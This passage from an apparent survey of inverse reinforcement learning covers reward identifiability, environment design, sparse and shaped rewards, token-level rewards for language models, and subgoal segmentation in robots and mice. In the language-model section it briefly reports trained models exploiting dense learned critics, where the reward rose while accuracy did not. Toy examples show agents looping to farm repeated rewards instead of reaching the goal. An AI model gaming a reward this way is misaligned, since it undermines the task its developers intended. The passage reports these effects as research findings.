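Someone who wants to use an inferred reward may not need the true one. Skalse and colleagues propose that the ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if any two rewards that the data can't distinguish lead to the same result. Potential shaping and successor redistribution are both harmless if the purpose is to find the best policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place. A robot trained on the "slipping" reward would still head right and reach the coffee machine as often as one trained on the coffee reward.

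Other uses of the same data fail the criterion. For example, the demonstrations don't determine whether the building's owner should pay to have the floor dried. Drying it would help a robot rewarded for getting coffee and hinder one rewarded for slipping, and the demonstrations fit both. Knowing only the optimal actions is enough to reproduce them, but not to predict how often a noisy-rational demonstrator would depart from them or to rank two mediocre policies.

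The learner could also collect a different kind of data. According to Skalse and colleagues, unlimited comparisons between short fragments of behaviour determine the reward of every possible transition, provided the person's choices follow the noisy-rational model. This is because the comparisons include a single step against no step, which reveals that step's reward. The noise assumption is demanding, since the learner has to infer exact differences in reward from how often the person makes mistakes. In a fixed environment, most of the other data sources they examine have similar ambiguities to demonstrations, so combining sources would help less than one might hope. Skalse and colleagues suggest using demonstrations from several environments.

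### Learning from two demonstrators

Cao and colleagues prove that observing two demonstrators with the same reward can be enough to determine that reward up to a constant, if the demonstrators have different discount factors or face sufficiently different transition dynamics. The constant cannot be determined from behaviour.

The corridor shows how this works. Assume that runs never end, and that the learner observes a patient demonstrator with discount factor γ₁ and an impatient one with γ₂. Each has its own unknown values, v₁ and v₂, but both must give the same reward for each move. If a move a takes the robot from s to s′, then

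λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂v₂(s′)

Three cells and two moves give six equations with six unknown values. Subtracting the equation for moving right from the one for moving left in the same cell removes v₁(s) and v₂(s) and gives the difference in w = γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ between the two cells that the moves lead to. The moves lead to the left and middle cells from the left cell, and to the left and right cells from the middle cell. These differences determine w in all three cells, up to a constant.

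The original equations then give v₁ − v₂, again up to a constant. Because γ₁ and γ₂ differ, the learner can solve for v₁ from w and v₁ − v₂, and then compute the reward. Any non-constant reward change that is shaping for the patient demonstrator would alter the impatient demonstrator's behaviour.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the general condition into one that a computer can easily check. Let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. For each action, write the matrices I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, then stack the results for all actions. With |S| states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

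rank = 2|S| − 1

The left half of the matrix generates all the reward changes that shaping can produce in one environment, and the right half does the same for the other. Each half has |S| columns, and both can generate constant changes, so the rank is at most 2|S| − 1. It reaches this maximum exactly when the two environments share only constant changes.

Rolland and colleagues checked 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and found the required rank of 35 every time. A 100-cell grid also met the rank condition when the two demonstrators' moves went astray at different rates, or when only their discount factors differed. One demonstrator can be enough if the learner knows the reward doesn't depend on the action. The condition for this is the same as for two discount factors in one environment.

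A learner can't identify rewards for things the demonstrators can't influence, however many demonstrators it observes. Suppose the state includes the weather, and a delivery robot gets a bonus on sunny days. The robot can't affect the weather, so the bonus never affects its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward isn't identifiable whenever part of the state evolves independently of both the agent's actions and the rest of the state.

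A learner can still make good decisions when the demonstrations leave the reward undetermined. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid with changing wind, using four demonstrators who each faced a different distribution of wind directions. The demonstrations didn't determine the reward, but any reward consistent with all four led to the optimal policy under other wind distributions. They also give another rank condition for when any reward that fits the observed environments must lead to the optimal policy in a particular new one.

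Prior knowledge of the reward's form can help too. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for outside reasons. With 400 states, identifying the reward required a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, all known quantities, it became exactly identifiable, with no unknown constant.

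The rank condition either holds or fails, so it is misleading when the environments differ only slightly and the learner has only an estimate of each policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) constructs a two-state example in which the demonstrator gets a reward of 1 for being in state 1. In one environment, the demonstrator's actions don't affect which state comes next. In the other, one action in one state has a tiny effect. The rank condition holds however small that effect is.

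But both demonstrators choose almost at random, because their choices hardly matter. The opposite of the true reward, −1 for being in state 1, therefore fits their behaviour almost perfectly. A learner with finite data could easily return this reward and then do badly wherever actions do matter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest replacing the yes-or-no condition with a graded one, based on the angles between the sets of reward changes that each environment leaves undetermined. Larger angles protect the learner better against errors in the estimated policies.

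### Choosing the environments

If some pairs of environments are far more informative than others, the learner benefits from choosing those pairs. Amin and Singh analyse an experimenter who can set any transition dynamics and watch an optimal demonstrator in each environment. They assume that the reward depends only on the state. Because the demonstrator makes no mistakes, the experimenter can at best recover the reward up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor.

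The procedure starts with a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs up the states and builds an environment in which the demonstrator can stay in its state or switch to the other state in its pair. Its choice shows which has the higher reward. One environment compares every pair in a round, so about log₂ d environments are enough to find the best of d states. A similar tournament finds the worst.

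The experimenter then offers a choice in each remaining state. The demonstrator can stay there forever, or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If it gambles, the state's reward is no higher than the gamble's average reward. Each step of a binary search over α halves the uncertainty, again for all states at once. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the whole procedure finds every reward to within ε using O(log(d/ε)) environments. With 100 states and ε = 0.01, that takes about 20 environments.

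Amin and Singh accept that such control is unrealistic, so they also consider an experimenter with a fixed list of environments. Their greedy algorithm picks the one guaranteed to remove the largest volume from the feasible reward set, then repeats. It needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy to remove almost the same volume. They tried the algorithm on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could add walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the reward estimate for at least one cell was off by more than 5, even for the best of many combinations of maze and settings.

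Later work deals with demonstrations that are noisy and hard to obtain. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that chooses environments adaptively. This made the inferred rewards more robust to changed dynamics, but the paper gives no guarantees on how many demonstrations the learner needs. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) provide such guarantees in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assuming an entropy-regularised demonstrator with known λ and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

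Their algorithm measures how much the optimal policy in each environment would change if the weights changed slightly. Demonstrations in an environment can't reveal changes that leave its optimal policy the same, such as potential shaping. At each round, the algorithm compares what each environment would reveal with what earlier demonstrations have revealed, and requests a demonstration where the potential gain is largest. These calculations need a rough estimate of the reward, so the algorithm first cycles through the environments in a warm-up phase.

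The analysis builds on Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proves that the squared error in the weights, counting only changes that affect behaviour, falls in proportion to 1/n after n demonstrations. Villin and colleagues extend this to environments the learner picks as it goes. After the warm-up, the loss from using the inferred reward in the worst of the available environments also falls roughly as 1/n. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. In any other environment, there may be an additional loss that no number of demonstrations can remove, because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

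Villin and colleagues tested the algorithm on random environments with 20 states and five actions, giving the learner ten to choose from and 100 demonstrations. When all ten revealed the same information, choosing between them made no difference. The benefit was greatest when some were near-duplicates and others unusual. They then measured the worst loss across 1,000 new environments:

| How the learner chose environments | Worst loss |
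|---|---|
| Active selection without a warm-up | 0.126 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | 0.136 |
| *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 0.165 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.196 |
| One environment throughout | 0.244 |

In a second test, the learner chose from 100 mazes with the same three goals. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of cycling through the mazes with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, so the learner can infer that no reachable cell is better than any other.

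The version without a warm-up did best in both tests, but the guarantees apply only to the version with one. The warm-up length required by the theory depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations instead. They suspect that the required length is longer than necessary. They have tested the method only in environments small enough to solve exactly, the largest with 49 states. The method also has to compute a separate optimal policy for each environment in use.

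## Sparse rewards and their dense equivalents

Demonstrations fit a sparse reward and its shaped, dense equivalents equally well, so an IRL method has to choose between them on other grounds. The choice matters because sparse rewards make it harder both to infer the reward and to train an agent on it.

Inference is hard because a distant reward barely affects the demonstrator's choices. In the hundred-cell corridor, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the coffee machine, a demonstrator fifty moves from the machine gets a value of 0.9⁴⁹ from a step towards it and 0.9⁵¹ from a step away, a difference of about 0.001. A noisy-rational demonstrator with β = 50 picks the right direction there only 51% of the time, compared with over 99.99% when it is one move away, so most of its steps give the learner almost no information about the reward. If the demonstrator walks straight to the machine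 instead, the model fits well only if the reward is about a hundred times larger or there are extra rewards along the way.

Training on a sparse reward is hard because an agent exploring at random may take a very long time to reach any rewarded state, and must then connect that reward to a long series of earlier actions (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations*). An agent that moves at random from the far end of the corridor needs 9,900 moves on average to reach the machine, a hundred times the shortest route. If every wrong move sent it back to the start, it would need about 10³⁰ moves. So a learner could infer a sparse reward perfectly and still be unable to train an agent on it.

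### One goal, three rewards

A shorter chain shows what a dense equivalent looks like. Its states are s0, s1, s2 and a goal that ends the run. The agent can move forward or back, and moving back from s0 leaves it there. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and γ = 0.9. The optimal values of the four states are 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0.

Using these values as the potentials gives a "value-shaped" reward. Using the potentials 0, 1, 2 and 0, which count the steps taken towards the goal, gives a "step-counting" reward.

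| Move | Original reward | Value-shaped | Step-counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| s1 to s2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| s2 to goal | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| s0, staying put | 0 | −0.081 | 0 |
| s1 back to s0 | 0 | −0.171 | −1 |
| s2 back to s1 | 0 | −0.19 | −1.1 |

Under the value-shaped reward, every correct move gives 0 and every wrong move gives a penalty equal to the value it loses. An agent can therefore find the best policy by picking the move with the higher immediate reward, without looking ahead. In *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2022) attribute this observation to Ng, Harada and Russell. However, computing these potentials exactly requires solving the task first.

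The step-counting reward penalises reaching the goal. The agent still goes there because moving back and forth between s1 and s2 forever gives a discounted return of −2, while finishing gives −1. Someone who read this reward without working out the optimal policy might conclude that the demonstrator wanted to avoid the goal.

An agent trained successfully on any of the three rewards reaches the goal by the shortest route, so its good performance doesn't show that the learner has recovered the goal.

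The three rewards can lead to different behavior when the available actions change. Suppose someone adds a door at s2 that ends the run, and the learner assigns it a reward of 0 because it has never seen the door used. Under the original reward, the agent ignores the door and continues to the goal for a reward of 1. Under the value-shaped reward, the agent is indifferent between leaving and continuing. Under the step-counting reward, it leaves through the door, even though the goal is one step away.

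### How methods choose

Ng and Russell's method prefers simple rewards. Suppose the demonstrator takes action a₁ in every state (relabelling the actions if necessary), and let P₁ and Pₐ be the transition matrices for a₁ and for another action a. If the reward R depends only on the state, the demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy. The condition therefore requires a₁ to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the method maximises a₁'s margin over the next-best action and penalises the sum of the rewards' absolute values. Raising the penalty leaves fewer states with non-zero rewards.

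This approach is still in use. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) return to Ng and Russell's formulation because its convexity helps with robustness and reproducibility. They rewrite it so that standard optimisation software can solve it.

A penalty on size doesn't always favour the sparser reward. In the chain, the original reward has one non-zero entry, of size 1. The value-shaped reward has three, but their sizes total only 0.442. The demonstrated moves beat the alternatives by the same margin under both rewards, so if the method could assign rewards to individual moves, it would select the value-shaped one. Ng and Russell's version avoids this mistake because its rewards depend only on the state, and the value-shaped reward can't be written that way.

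The Laplacian prior in Bayesian IRL has the same effect when a method picks the most probable reward, which can be exactly zero in some states. The posterior mean reward, which Ramachandran and Amir use to choose a policy, almost never has exact zeros because it averages many rewards that are non-zero in different states.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* takes the opposite view. It treats "degenerate or sparse rewards" as the main ambiguity to remove, because they may not distinguish the demonstrators' behaviour from worse behaviour. Its example is a constant reward. A reward given only for one step that good and bad policies take equally often would have the same fault.

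The method requires rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. For each demonstrator k, it needs the share of discounted time dₖ(s,a) that the demonstrator spends on each pair, and an upper limit εₖ on how far its average reward falls short of the best possible. A reward r is feasible if there are numbers v(s) such that

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state and action

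(1 − γ)E[v(s₀)] − Σ r(s,a)dₖ(s,a) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator

The first condition makes v at least as large as the optimal value. The second keeps each demonstrator's value within that demonstrator's limit of v, and therefore within the same limit of the optimal value. Both conditions are linear, so a linear program can search the whole feasible set.

A constant reward passes both tests, so the method adds others. It can require every action that no demonstrator took to be worse than the best available action by at least a margin δ. If the performance gap between two demonstrators is known, the reward must also match it. The method then picks the remaining reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over a deliberately poor policy, such as acting at random.

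This rules out constant rewards but not sparse ones in general. Under the chain's original reward, a demonstrator that goes straight to the goal has a value of 0.81 from s0, while an agent that moves at random has a value of about 0.43, so the reward clearly separates the two.

The paper first tests the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, comparing it with a maximum-entropy method that fits the noisy-rational model to all the demonstrators. In one version, each new demonstrator knows one more shortcut than the last. In the other, each knows a single, different shortcut, so none is close to optimal. The scores show how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy under the inferred reward, so lower is better:

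| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One shortcut each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One shortcut each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method does badly in the second version because it rewards whatever the demonstrators do most often, and for any given shortcut, 19 of the 20 walk past it. The feasible-set method only requires each demonstrator to be close enough to optimal, so it can combine what they know. But a constant reward would get a perfect score of 0 on this measure because it makes every policy optimal, so the scores can't show whether the method has dealt with degenerate rewards.

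A second experiment is more informative on that point. Five demonstrators each know how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learns to score their answers. The test measures how often the learned score ranks a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. The feasible-set method averages 70%, the maximum-entropy method 32%, and a constant reward would get 50%. The feasible-set method still depends on the limits εₖ, which users often won't know. The paper suggests starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data.

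Which preference is right depends on the task and on what the reward is for. If the demonstrator cares about one outcome, such as a delivered coffee, a sparse reward is easier to inspect and more likely to remain correct after a change like the new door. But preferring zeros can remove small penalties that matter to the demonstrator, such as for discomfort on a bumpy road, or rewards for real subgoals. Requiring rewards to separate good behaviour from bad makes them more useful for training, but the margin treats untried actions as mistakes. If two routes are equally good and every demonstrator happens to take the same one, the method will wrongly penalise the other. A developer who only needs an agent for the original environment can sensibly train it on a dense equivalent and keep the sparse version as the hypothesis about what the demonstrator wants.

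### When the sparse reward is already known

Many methods that combine demonstrations with sparse rewards start with the true reward instead of inferring one, and use the demonstrations to help an agent obtain it. Guo and colleagues study a robot arm that gets a reward of 1 for inserting a peg into a hole and 0 otherwise. They collect 40 demonstrations with one hole and want the arm to learn to insert pegs into holes with different shapes or positions, where copying the demonstrations may fail.

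They estimate the value of each demonstrated state from the discounted reward that followed it, and use these estimates as potentials to shape the reward in the new task. Because the demonstrations cover few states, they push the estimates for other states towards 0 so that arbitrary values don't influence the arm's behavior. They also use a higher discount factor in the new task. In the chain, keeping the potentials at 0.81, 0.9 and 1 but raising γ to 0.95 gives the first two correct moves rewards of 0.045 and 0.05 instead of 0, which encourages the agent to follow the demonstrated path.

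The method outperformed earlier ways of learning from demonstrations on these insertion tasks. Bad potentials can slow the agent down, but the task is still defined by the known reward, which an IRL learner doesn't have.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues also assume a known reward. It arrives only at the end of each run, and the demonstrations may be mediocre. The agent at first imitates the demonstrations while favouring actions it has rarely tried. Whenever one of its own runs receives more reward than the worst demonstration, it adds that run to the set it imitates, so knowing the reward lets it surpass the demonstrators.

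*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses a fixed reward instead of a known or inferred one. It gives a reward of 1 to every demonstrated step and 0 to every step the agent takes itself, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on an equal mix of the two. Learned values spread backwards from the demonstrations, so the agent also learns to return to the demonstrated states when it strays from them. Copying actions alone gives it no guidance there. On games and simulated robots, SQIL outperformed plain copying and was competitive with a more complex method that learns its reward signal.

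These rewards don't describe what the demonstrator wants. When the agent copies a demonstrated step, the copy gets 0, so the same action in the same state has two different rewards. Giving each action in each state a fixed reward wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose each of the three correct moves in the chain earned 1 and every other move earned 0. From s2, finishing would earn 1, but moving back and forth between s2 and s1 forever would earn 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, so an agent maximizing this reward would never reach the goal.

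### Inferring denser rewards for text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the usual model, the state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and each action adds a token. The state therefore contains the full history, so a reward for a correct finished answer is Markovian. It is also very sparse, since in an answer of a thousand tokens, the first 999 receive no reward.

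Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Imitation* that a dense reward can be obtained with almost no extra work. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on demonstrated answers by raising the probability of each demonstrated token. Li and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a form of IRL in which the logarithm of a token's probability is a shaped version of the task reward. Cao and colleagues' formula gives the same reward, λ log π(a|s), when λ = 1 and every state has the same value. Like the chain's value-shaped reward, this reward is close to 0 for choices the demonstrator would almost certainly make and strongly negative for those it would avoid.

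Log-probabilities are never positive, so an agent rewarded with them learns to keep its answers short. Li and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log-probability that the same model assigned halfway through fine-tuning. The resulting reward is high for tokens that the second half of fine-tuning made more likely. In one example, they changed an overtime rate in a worked answer from 1.2 to 2.2, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit.

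They then trained four models further, either giving each token its own reward or giving the same total at the end of the answer. Token-level rewards did better for all four models on all four benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, a judge model chose the Mistral model's answers over those of its fine-tuned starting point 61% of the time after training with token-level rewards and 47% after training with the end-only reward. For the other three models, the gap was one to three percentage points. Since both versions give any finished answer the same total, the advantage comes from easier learning rather than a better account of the demonstrator's goal.

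Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found nearly the reverse. They train a critic alongside the language model to tell good reasoning from bad. The good examples are the demonstrations and any of the language model's own attempts that reach the same final answer. The bad examples are attempts that reach a different answer and demonstrations with errors inserted. The critic's confidence becomes the reward, and they train the two models in alternation. They compare critics that score only the last token, every fifteenth token or every token.

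They tested three models on school mathematics, medical reasoning and a broad science benchmark. A critic that scored only the last token produced the best of the trained models in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject. One model's accuracy on the mathematics problems was 86% with this critic, 79% with scores every fifteen tokens and 38% with scores on every token, compared with 70% for ordinary fine-tuning. With denser critics, the learned reward sometimes kept rising while accuracy did not.

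The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues spread out one fixed reward, whereas Fanconi and colleagues train a separate critic for each density, and a critic that scores every token makes more mistakes for the language model to exploit. In the training step, Fanconi and colleagues also average the scores over each answer and give every token the same credit, so their dense version has the extra noise without the usual benefit of showing which tokens helped.

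Denser critics helped locate mistakes, which a single score at the end cannot do. Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into each of a set of correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With critics that scored every token, this drop fell within one token of the error in 48–66% of cases, 36 to 54 percentage points above chance. The inserted errors were swapped operators and altered numbers, and the critics had also trained on artificially corrupted solutions, so they may do worse on subtler mistakes.

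*rePIRL* (2026), which also learns token-level rewards from demonstrations, notes that developers can edit an inferred reward, which is another reason to infer one even when copying works. If the demonstrator's reasoning is correct but full of redundant steps, for example, the paper suggests adding a length penalty.

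## Dividing demonstrations into segments with different rewards

A single reward for the coffee errand needs memory. But if the learner splits the demonstration at the coffee machine, each part has a simple Markovian reward. The first part gives 1 for reaching the machine, and the second gives 1 for reaching the office. Each part is also shorter than the whole errand, so its reward affects the demonstrator's first few moves more strongly.

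Methods based on this idea typically assume that a hidden variable zₜ records which of K simple rewards is active at step t, and that the demonstrator acts on that reward alone:

P(aₜ|sₜ, zₜ = k) ∝ exp(βQₖ(sₜ,aₜ))

Qₖ denotes the action values under reward k. The demonstrations contain only states and actions, so the learner has to infer both the rewards and the points where the reward changes.

The usual tool is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The learner first uses its current guess at the rewards to calculate the probability that each one was active at each moment. It then refits each reward, weighting every observed action by that probability. In the corridor, suppose the current guess is the machine reward and the office reward above, equally likely beforehand, with γ = 0.9 and β = 10. The same calculation as in Bayesian IRL gives the move right from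 the middle cell a weight of 87% for the machine reward, while the later move left counts mostly towards the office reward. Each round of EM fits the data at least as well as the last, but a poor starting guess can lead to a poor segmentation.

### Subgoals for robots

Early work on segments aimed to train robots on long tasks from a handful of demonstrations. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, short for hierarchical IRL, look for the segments before inferring any rewards. They assume that a task is a sequence of subgoals and that the demonstrator's motion changes character at each one. A driver who is parallel parking, for example, pulls forward and then reverses into the space. The method has four steps:

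1. **Find changes in motion.** Within a segment, the next point on the trajectory is roughly a linear function of the current one, xₜ₊₁ = Aᵢxₜ + noise. The learner fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to short windows of the demonstrations, with each component capturing one linear pattern, and marks the moments when the best-fitting component changes.
2. **Cluster them.** The learner groups the marked points by position and time. Each cluster is a region where the demonstrations tend to change motion, and becomes a subgoal. The clustering method also chooses the number of clusters.
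3. **Add progress to the state.** A vector v has one entry per subgoal. Entry i changes from 0 to 1 when the robot enters region i, but only if entry i − 1 is already 1.
4. **Infer the reward.** Maximum-entropy IRL fits a reward of the form f(s,a)·θ_f + v·θ_s, where f lists ordinary features such as position. A reinforcement learning agent then trains on this reward.

In that formula, the weights θ_f are the same in every segment, and only the second term depends on progress. If that term's weights are positive, the agent receives more reward at every step after reaching another subgoal, which gives it an incentive to move on to the next region. Skipping ahead brings no extra reward, because subgoals count only when reached in order. The memory is also small, since k subgoals in a fixed order allow only k + 1 different progress vectors.

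Putting a reward at the end of each segment without changing how the state is defined can lead the agent to collect the same reward forever. In the corridor, suppose the agent gets 1 every time it enters the coffee machine's cell and 1 for entering the office, which ends the run. From the middle, fetching and delivering coffee is then worth 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Going back and forth between the middle and the machine forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, so the agent never delivers anything. Giving each reward only once would prevent this, but the agent would then have to remember which rewards it had already collected.

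Krishnan and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a grid with a goal on each side of a narrow passage. The second goal gives a reward only after the agent has reached the first, so the right direction in the passage depends on whether it has done so. On one of their two planning tasks of this kind, agents without segments scored at most about 0.99, while HIRL scored 1.84. A version of HIRL that kept the segmentation but dropped the IRL step scored 1.83. Dividing the task therefore accounts for nearly all the improvement in the best score, although the inferred rewards usually made training faster.

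Their most detailed test was simulated parallel parking, with noisy steering and five demonstrations. After 1,250 training episodes, the HIRL agent parked successfully 93% of the time, compared with 60% for IRL without segments and 17% for copying the demonstrated actions. The gap between HIRL and IRL without segments later closed. Their best policies from any point in training succeeded 97% and 95% of the time, respectively.

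Hiding the car's speed from the agent made a bigger difference. The car passes through similar positions when it pulls forward and when it reverses, so the agent can't tell which stage it is in, like the robot in the middle cell. After 2,000 episodes, HIRL succeeded 86% of the time and the version without segments less than 10%. Their best results during training were 96% and 44%. Segments can also slow training. In a maze with only one route, ordinary IRL already revealed the path, and HIRL took 60% longer to train.

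Krishnan and colleagues developed the method into sequential windowed IRL, first in *SWIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) and then at greater length in *SWIRL* (2019). The later version discards clusters that don't appear in every demonstration, and replaces the progress vector with the number of the furthest region reached. It also changes how the local rewards are set:

Rᵢ(s) = −(s − μᵢ)ᵀCᵢ(s − μᵢ)

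This penalizes the squared distance to μᵢ, the centre of the next region. The matrix Cᵢ is the inverse of the covariance of the states in the segment, so the penalty is larger in directions where the demonstrations varied little. For example, if a surgeon always kept a tool at the same height while moving it sideways, the robot would receive a large penalty for changing the tool's height.

The method needs only a record of states, without actions or a model of the transition dynamics. But it does not infer which reward would make the demonstrator's choices sensible, so it cannot distinguish whether height varies little because the surgeon cares about it or because nothing disturbed it. The method also assumes that every demonstration succeeds and reaches the regions in the same order, which excludes tasks with two acceptable orders. In experiments that included a surgical robot handling deformable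 material, it needed fewer practice runs than reinforcement learning alone and fewer demonstrations than copying.

### Inferring the number of subgoals, or asking for them

Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, criticise HIRL for working in isolated stages, each passing a single estimate to the next. If the first stage cuts a demonstration in the wrong place, the reward stage can't correct the mistake.

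They build on a 2012 model by Michini and How, which jointly infers the subgoals and which actions belong to each. Each subgoal is a reward at a single state, and the demonstrator chooses each action to reach one subgoal, following the noisy-rational model. The number of subgoals has no fixed limit. Before accounting for the action, the learner gives an existing subgoal a probability proportional to the number of actions already assigned to it, and a new subgoal a probability proportional to a constant α. If one subgoal has six actions, another has three and α = 1, these probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. The learner therefore adds a subgoal only when the existing ones explain an action badly.

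Michini and How's model does not use the order of the actions. It can assign a subgoal to each recorded action, but it has no rule for which subgoal would be active in a new situation. Šošić and colleagues make the assignments depend on place and time, so neighbouring states or moments tend to share a subgoal. Their model predicted behaviour better than the original model and other IRL methods on every task they tried, even when the true reward was dense and did not consist of subgoals.

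A person can also supply the subgoals. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) start with one or two full demonstrations and ask a person to mark the states that every successful run must pass through, such as the exit from a room. The agent attempts each stretch between these states. If it takes too many steps, the person demonstrates that stretch alone, and the agent treats its failed attempt as an example of what to avoid.

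Pan and colleagues tested this on grids of up to 32 by 32 cells and a parking task with about 5,000 states. Their agent generally needed fewer demonstrated steps than standard maximum-entropy IRL or an interactive method that repeated the whole demonstration after each failure. Random subgoals did about as well on the smallest grid but failed on the 16-by-16 one. A shortest-path program produced the demonstrations, so the results don't show how much effort the method would save real people.

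A state that every run must pass through isn't necessarily one the demonstrator values. People use a doorway because walls block the other routes. If the learner puts a reward in the doorway and someone later opens a second door nearer the goal, the agent may still detour through the first. Subgoals that HIRL finds from changes in motion have the same weakness.

Most of this robotics work was done in the 2010s on small tasks. Larger systems since then, such as the robot policy RT-1, learn to act from demonstrations without inferring rewards. Much of the newer research on segments is on animals, whose goals researchers can't specify in advance.

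### Mice in a labyrinth

The main dataset comes from Rosenberg and colleagues (2021), who let mice run freely for seven hours in a dark maze with 127 nodes. Ten water-deprived mice could drink from a port at one end node, at most once every 90 seconds. Ten others had unlimited water outside the experiment, and their maze had no port.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, model a mouse whose motives change gradually. The reward for node s at time t is

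rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s)

Each uₖ is a fixed map of rewards over the maze, and the weight αₖ,ₜ sets how much that map matters at time t. Each weight changes by a small random amount ε from one second to the next, so αₖ,ₜ = αₖ,ₜ₋₁ + ε. Using two maps cuts the number of unknowns for a 20-step trajectory from 2,540 separate rewards to 294. The learner alternates between improving the maps with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed.

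Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select about 200 similar trajectories from each group of mice. For the thirsty mice, they recovered one map with a high reward at the port and another with a high reward at the entrance, which the mice used as home. The port was more rewarding than home for about the first six seconds, after which home became more rewarding. For the other mice, they found a home map and an "explore" map that rewarded many nodes inside the maze. The model predicted the mice's moves on held-out trajectories much better than two IRL methods with a fixed reward.

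In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) assume that a mouse switches abruptly between K rewards. The active reward follows a Markov chain, with a fixed probability Λᵢⱼ of moving from reward i to reward j. They fit the model by EM, using the whole trajectory to infer which reward was probably active at each step, and recover each reward by solving a set of linear equations. They fix K in advance, partly because earlier nonparametric models often created redundant rewards and switched rapidly between them.

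This model predicted held-out moves better than Ashwood and colleagues' model on the same selected trajectories for both groups of mice. Zhu and colleagues take the result as evidence that motives change in steps, but the two models also differ in other ways. In a simulated grid, the newer method did better even when both used a single reward, so part of its advantage comes from how it solves for rewards. It also lets each trajectory switch at its own time, whereas Ashwood and colleagues fit one set of weights to all trajectories. Shared weights will average abrupt switches into a smooth curve if mice switch at different moments. Separate timing may fit better even if motives change smoothly, but at different speeds.

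Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice choosing between two water spouts, only one of which gave water. The rewarded side changed once a mouse was choosing it reliably. They used the last three choices and outcomes as the state and found three modes. In "exploitation", the mouse stayed with a spout that had given water and left one that hadn't, and it chose correctly 86% of the time. In "disengaged", it chose at random after an error and was correct 64% of the time. In "exploration", it tended to switch spouts whether or not its last choice had been rewarded, and was correct 56% of the time.

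*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds two kinds of memory. Its algorithm, SWIRL (switching IRL), is different from the robotics algorithm of the same name. The probability of the next active reward depends on the mouse's location as well as the current reward, P(zₜ₊₁|zₜ,sₜ). Each reward can also depend on the mouse's previous location, through a simple form of state augmentation. The model can therefore represent a mouse that wants to reach the port but not to stay there.

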